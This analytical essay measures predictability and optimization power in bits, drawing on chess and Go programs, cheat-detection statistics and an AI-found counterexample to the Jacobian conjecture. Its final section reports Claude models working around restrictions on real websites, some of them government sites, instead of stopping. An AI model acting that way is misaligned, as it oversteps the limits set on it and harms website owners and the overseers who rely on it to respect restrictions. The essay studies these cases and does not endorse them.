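These are bits of odds, which differ slightly from bits of optimization power. Suppose draws never happen and an agent beats an opponent of its own strength. A baseline player rated 400 points lower would win one game in 11 against the same opponent, so the agent's win counts as 3.46 bits of optimization power. With a baseline player rated 800 points lower, it counts as 6.66 bits.

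Ratings also help with saturation. A grandmaster's results against a beginner can't show how far apart the two players are, but we can compare them through a series of players in between. This assumes that the odds multiply from one step to the next, which is only roughly true. Regan and colleagues note that weaker players score a few percentage points more than the formula predicts.

The result also depends on which players are in the series. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, entered a program on Lichess, a free chess website, where it reached a rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. That difference of 596 points equals 5 bits. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because people resign lost positions while programs play on, people and programs rarely play each other, and other programs punish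 its occasional mistakes more severely.

In chess, a perfect player may not be much stronger than the best existing players. In 2015 the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, had a rating of 2850, and the best programs were above 3200. *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) estimated that even perfect play would rate below 3500. If so, a perfect player would lead Carlsen by at most 650 points, which is 5.4 bits of odds and an expected score of 0.98.

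### The predictability gap in real games

*Maia* is a series of programs that predict which move a human player with a given rating will make. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced the third version, Maia-3, in three sizes. The smallest has an average surprisal of 2.0 bits per move. It also forecasts whether the game will end in a win, a draw or a loss, with an average surprisal of 1.06 bits. (These are the reported losses of 1.387 and 0.736, converted on the usual assumption that they use natural logarithms.)

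If the program is calibrated, its average surprisal equals its entropy. One player's 40 moves then have an entropy of about 80 bits, and the simple gap is about 79 bits. Someone who thought 30 legal moves were equally likely at each turn would have 196 bits of uncertainty, so the program removes more than half of that uncertainty.

As in the invented Kasparov game, a player's superiority hardly shows in the simple gap. Being certain of the result would widen the gap by only 1.06 bits, about half as much as one more move would, so any sign of superior strength has to come from the moves.

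### Which players are hardest to predict

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master, began studying this after accusations of cheating at the 2006 world championship match. He started from the premise, restated in *Chess Research and Public Interests* (Regan, 2026), that a strong player is more likely to find the best move when the alternatives are much worse. A chess engine, a program built to play as well as possible, can measure how much worse they are.

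*Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) describes how Regan's model uses these measurements. The model represents a player's skill with two numbers and combines them with the engine's evaluations to estimate the probability that the player will choose the move the engine rates highest. If this probability is 1/2 in each of 400 positions, the expected number of matches is 200, with a standard deviation of 10. A player with 240 matches is four standard deviations above that, around the level that raises suspicion in practice.

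This test catches cheats because their moves are too easy for a strong engine to predict. Honest players also become slightly easier for an engine to predict as they improve. According to Microsoft's *The human side of AI for chess*, a version of the engine Stockfish that looked five moves ahead matched just under 35% of moves by players rated 1100 and just over 35% of moves by players rated 1900.

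Those figures are low because playing well and predicting people are different skills. *Chess and Informatics* (Regan, 2017) quotes the designers of an early chess computer, who wrote in 1990 that it "reaches the same ends by different means" from human thought. Strong engines also predict each other imperfectly, agreeing on the best move only 75 to 80% of the time in the tests that *Predicating Predictivity* describes. Some of the disagreement probably comes from positions with several equally good moves, where even a better predictor would have no basis for choosing one.

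The first Maia programs instead learned from human games, each from players in a narrow range of ratings. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that they predicted players' moves with accuracies from 46% to just over 52%. The lowest accuracy came from using the program trained on 1900-rated players to predict the moves of 1100-rated players. *Maia-2* (2024) reports that accuracy fell substantially both when the program trained on weak players predicted strong players' moves and when the one trained on strong players predicted weak players' moves.

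These programs show how players at one level would move, though, which is not quite what those players would expect of someone better. A weak player predicting a champion's move would at least look for the strongest one they could find.

The largest Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of human moves. Monroe and colleagues give it the players' ratings, so it doesn't have this kind of mismatch. Its accuracy seems to level off at around 50% for weak and intermediate players. It is higher for strong players but drops again above a rating of about 2600. Those players might be too sophisticated for the program, or it might lack examples because few people play that well. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025), which used a much simpler method, also found the largest loss of accuracy for novices and experts.

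Monroe and colleagues explain the pattern by separating randomness from sophistication. Weak players are inconsistent, so even an excellent predictor will often be wrong about them, while strong players are more consistent but have reasons that are harder to work out. Two of their experiments support this. Giving the program the previous seven positions as well as the current one improved its predictions mostly for weak players, perhaps because the earlier positions revealed something about the individual. Making the program larger helped several times as much with strong players as with weak ones.

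The second experiment comes close to measuring Vingean uncertainty, since it compares a small predictor and a large one that have the same information. The part of the uncertainty that a better predictor can remove grows with the player's strength, as we'd expect. The total uncertainty seems to fall over most of the range, because strong players choose less randomly.

Some of the remaining prediction error comes from missing information. Maia-3 isn't given the time the players have left. For *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two otherwise similar programs, one with clock data and one without. Including clock data raised accuracy by 0.73 percentage points overall and by 2.45 points when a player had less than 5% of their starting time left. The improvement was larger for strong players than for weak ones, so someone using a predictor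 without clock data could mistake good time management for deep thinking. Their largest program predicted 56.8% of the moves in games from May 2026, compared with 55.5% for Maia-3.

Players far above human level aren't always much harder to predict than people. Ruoss and colleagues trained a small network to predict Stockfish's moves, and it was right 56.7% of the time. Maia-3 predicts human moves at almost exactly the same rate, though the positions and the predicting programs differ.

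Stronger players can also choose to be predictable. Between 2005 and 2008, teams of people and computers played in tournaments where they could consult any program. From the quality of the moves, Regan and colleagues estimate that the best teams played at a rating of 3106, compared with 2985 for the best programs playing alone. Excluding everything after move 60 narrows the difference to 56 points. The teams also steered more often into positions with only one reasonable move, where any competent observer could guess what came next. Professional pinball players similarly avoid the chaotic parts of the table.

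### Randomized players that people have built

A program is a randomized player if it draws each move from its own forecast of what a person would do. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) built one called Allie from 91 million human games. Several versions of Allie played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess.

One version sampled its moves from the forecast for a player of its opponent's strength. Against opponents rated 1100, it performed at 1134, so it was about as good as the players it imitated. Against opponents rated 2500, it performed at 2136. This 364-point shortfall corresponds to an expected score of 0.11, or odds of 8 to 1 against it, which is 3 bits.

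Yudkowsky's thought experiment predicts the second result but not the first. The difference probably comes from how much of the players' reasoning the network can model. If it can roughly model why an 1100-rated player would choose a move, its copy makes good and bad moves where such a player would. It can't do this for a 2500-rated player, so it gives some probability to plausible moves that lose, and the copy sometimes plays them.

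If we ignore draws, a win by a real 2500-rated player against an equal opponent counts as 3.2 bits of optimization power over this copy. Because the real player wins only half of such games, the inequality between uncertainty and success gives a minimum of 0.68 bits of uncertainty per game, though the inequality is only a guide in chess. Programs like these typically have about 80 bits of uncertainty per game.

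Another version of Allie looked ahead before moving, examining an average of 50 possible continuations, with more in positions where a person would think for longer. Against 2500-rated opponents it performed at 2528, which was 392 points higher than the version that sampled its moves. Its accuracy at predicting human moves rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%. One predictor can therefore get nearly the same share of moves right as another and still play far worse, just as a mediocre player can foresee most of a champion's moves and still play far worse than the champion.

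Dziwniel and Lu used a strong engine to measure how much each sampled move lost, in hundredths of a pawn. For players rated 1200 to 2500, their program's moves were about as good on average as the human moves in the same positions, even in severe time trouble. A version without clock information was too weak when players had plenty of time and too strong, by 15 hundredths of a pawn per move, when they were in severe time trouble. In those positions, people blundered on 11.6% of moves and this version on 9.5%. It seems to have learned an average of calm and hurried play. Its moves still got worse in time trouble, presumably because the positions tend to be different, but less than people's did.

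A randomized copy of a player plays better than the original if the hidden fact makes the original play badly, because the copy's moves don't depend on that fact.

### Always playing the likeliest move

A program can always choose the move to which it assigns the highest probability, instead of sampling. The version of Allie that does this, when set to imitate 2500-rated players, performed at 2260 against opponents of that strength. This was 124 points better than sampling but 240 points below the players it imitated.

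Choosing the move that weaker players are most likely to make can produce better play than their own. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three networks on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. When the networks almost always played their most likely move, the first two reached ratings of around 1500, but the third did no better than the players it learned from.

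They also proved that sampling can't produce this effect. Suppose several players contribute equally to the training data in every position, and each move has a quality score. A perfect imitator that samples will play each player's moves equally often, so its average score will be the average of the players' scores, which can't exceed the best player's.

Choosing the most likely move works more like a vote. If every player finds the best move 40% of the time and makes many different mistakes the rest of the time, the sampling program will find the best move 40% of the time, while the program that plays the most likely move will find it every time. But if most players make the same mistake, the second program will make it every time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that the 1500-rated players were too alike for voting to help, and their games did show less variety.

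| Players imitated | Copy that samples | Copy that plays the likeliest move |
|---|---|---|
| Rated about 1100 (Allie) | 1134 | Not tested |
| Rated about 2500 (Allie) | 2136 | 2260 |
| Rated up to 1000 (*Transcendence*) | No better than 1000 | About 1500 |
| Rated up to 1300 (*Transcendence*) | No better than 1300 | About 1500 |
| Rated up to 1500 (*Transcendence*) | No better than 1500 | No better than 1500 |

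Most of the gain came from a few positions. Playing the most likely move raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions, presumably those where a weak player is most likely to blunder.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect *skill denoising* and distinguishes it from *skill selection* and *skill generalization*. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes generalization as combining the strengths of different experts into new and better strategies. Generalization would matter more for Vingean uncertainty, because nobody in the training data would have played that way. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say that denoising gives no evidence of this kind of novelty.

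### What imitation does to Vinge's principle

The networks in *Transcendence* learned only to predict people's moves, yet became stronger players than those people. Vinge's principle is sometimes taken to rule this out, but it implies that someone who could predict a player's every move could play at least as well as that player, which allows the predictor to be better.

The network trained on players rated up to 1000 plays about 500 points above them, giving it odds of about 18 to 1 against them. Yet it always plays the move it predicts those players would choose most often. Anyone who could reliably identify the most popular move could predict the network completely, and would also reach 1500 by playing those moves. No single 1000-rated player can do this, because each has their own blind spots.

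Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to reproduce Stockfish's evaluations of 15 billion possible moves, then had it play whichever move it rated highest. Unlike Stockfish, the network doesn't search through future positions. In games against other programs it reached an Elo rating of 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied the evaluations. The difference of 414 points corresponds to 3.4 bits of odds. The network predicted Stockfish's evaluations imperfectly and played worse than Stockfish, as we would expect from the principle.

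Monroe and colleagues have since trained a network that also plays without searching and reaches 2466 on the same scale. It learned from games in which the engine Leela Chess Zero did search. These networks show that a predictor can anticipate the result of an agent's thinking without following the agent's steps. Vinge's principle is therefore about how well the predictor can choose moves.

The networks can also be unpredictable because of a flaw rather than superior insight. Ruoss and colleagues found that when several moves all seemed certain to win, their network would switch between plans and sometimes fail to finish the game. They had to add a rule that used Stockfish to choose in such positions.

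### Whether surprising moves are good news

When a strong player makes a surprising move, an observer who trusts them should become more confident that the player will win. We could test this on real games between players with very different ratings, using a program at the weaker player's level to forecast the moves and the result. Among positions that the program scored as equally promising, we would compare how often the stronger player won after a surprising move and after an unsurprising one.

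A strong engine couldn't judge the positions for this test. If its evaluations were perfect, even the best move would only leave them unchanged, and every other move would lower them. Allie is suitable because it predicts both moves and results, but Zhang, Jacob and colleagues don't report this comparison, and neither do Monroe and colleagues.

*Predicating Predictivity* comes close with a proposed test for cheating. The test compares the surprisal of a player's moves with the surprisal that the forecasts themselves lead us to expect:

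$$z = \frac{\text{total surprisal} - \text{total entropy of the forecasts}}{\text{standard deviation of the total surprisal}}$$

Suppose the forecasts for a hundred moves have 2 bits of entropy each, and the total surprisal has a standard deviation of 15 bits. A player whose moves total 245 bits of surprisal is then three standard deviations above the expected 200. A total far enough above the expected one would suggest that no human of that rating plays this way. But the test doesn't take into account who won, and a drunk player might also get a high total.

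Some indirect evidence suggests that a surprising move is more likely to be bad when a person makes it than when a computer does, especially if the person is short of time. Regan and colleagues found that people in equally good positions scored 2 to 3% less when it was their turn to move than when it was their opponent's, probably because whoever moves next has the first chance to blunder. The effect was absent in games between computers.

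*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) cites evidence that a few well-timed engine moves can have a disproportionate effect on a game's result. This shows that a much stronger player's moves are valuable at the right moment, but it doesn't show whether the surprising ones are more valuable than the rest.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Commentators at first thought that its now-famous move 37 in the second game might be a mistake. DeepMind estimated the probability that a human would have played it at 1 in 10,000, which is a surprisal of 13.3 bits. AlphaGo won that game, and won the match by four games to one.

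The 13.3 bits measure how unlike a human AlphaGo was on that turn, because the estimate was a forecast of human play. They don't measure optimization power. That would require the probability that a human would play *any* move at least as good, and other good moves may have been available. An observer who knew how AlphaGo worked would have forecast its moves differently.

Surprises of this size may not be rare. A Go position can have more than 200 legal moves. If 200 of them each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, people will play one of them on 2% of their turns, or about ten times in 500 moves, which is roughly how many AlphaGo made in the match.

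Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which DeepMind thought as unlikely as AlphaGo's move 37, led to AlphaGo's only defeat. AlphaGo then played several strange moves that were mistakes. Move 37 is a good example of an unforeseen means to a foreseeable end, but we remember it because it worked. To learn whether surprising moves are usually good moves or mistakes, we'd have to count the failures as well.

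### A counterexample that is easy to check

In Go and chess, we know the legal moves and who won, but AI systems now work on problems with no agreed baseline. By July 2026, for example, people using the AI model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for decades.

The conjecture concerns polynomial functions that map a space to itself. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a function stretches or shrinks volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can undo the original. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions.

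In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calls the counterexample extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. As in the factoring example, mathematicians knew exactly what would count as a counterexample and could check one with routine algebra, but they couldn't say which polynomials it would contain.

However, they could foresee only that if the model produced a valid counterexample, the counterexample would have certain properties. Nobody could have been nearly certain beforehand that the model would produce one, since for all anyone knew the conjecture was true. They therefore lacked the confidence that the airport visitor has that the car will arrive.

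To turn "highly unlikely to be found by brute force" into a score in bits, we would have to decide which candidates the search would try. Suppose they are polynomial functions in three dimensions whose coefficients are whole numbers from −10 to 10. If we allow degrees up to 5, a function has 168 coefficients and takes 738 bits to specify. Up to degree 10, it has 858 coefficients and takes 3,769 bits. But the score depends on what share of the candidates are counterexamples, which nobody knows, and that share may change as we add candidates.

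We could instead use human mathematicians as the baseline. They had failed for decades, so their chance of success was low, but we can't tell whether it was one in a hundred or one in a billion, a difference of about 23 bits.

### Models that work around restrictions

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, a model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

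Anyone who knew that the models were trained to complete tasks could have predicted that they would keep trying, but the particular workarounds were harder to foresee. In that respect the cases fit the Vingean pattern. They also suggest that predicting that a system will pursue its task may not be enough for safety, because a person can be right about that and still not know what the system will do to other people's websites on the way.

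These cases don't establish that the models outthought anyone. An engineer might have found some of the workarounds in minutes, had anyone looked. If so, those workarounds were surprising because people weren't paying attention or lacked information, not because the models were smarter (Vingean unpredictability).

To calculate optimization power, we would first need a ranking of outcomes. A successful workaround ranks high if we only care whether the task is finished. If we also care about the restriction, stopping ranks higher and the workaround may score almost nothing. We would also need a baseline, such as how often a weaker model would finish the same tasks. If it would finish half of them, finishing one scores 1 bit, and if it would finish one in a thousand, finishing one scores about 10 bits.

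We also can't work out the predictor's surprisal afterwards. Anthropic investigated these actions because they were unintended, so, like the most famous moves in Go, they are not a fair sample. To measure how surprising the models were, someone would have had to record probabilities for their next actions before each run, and keep the forecasts for uneventful runs too.
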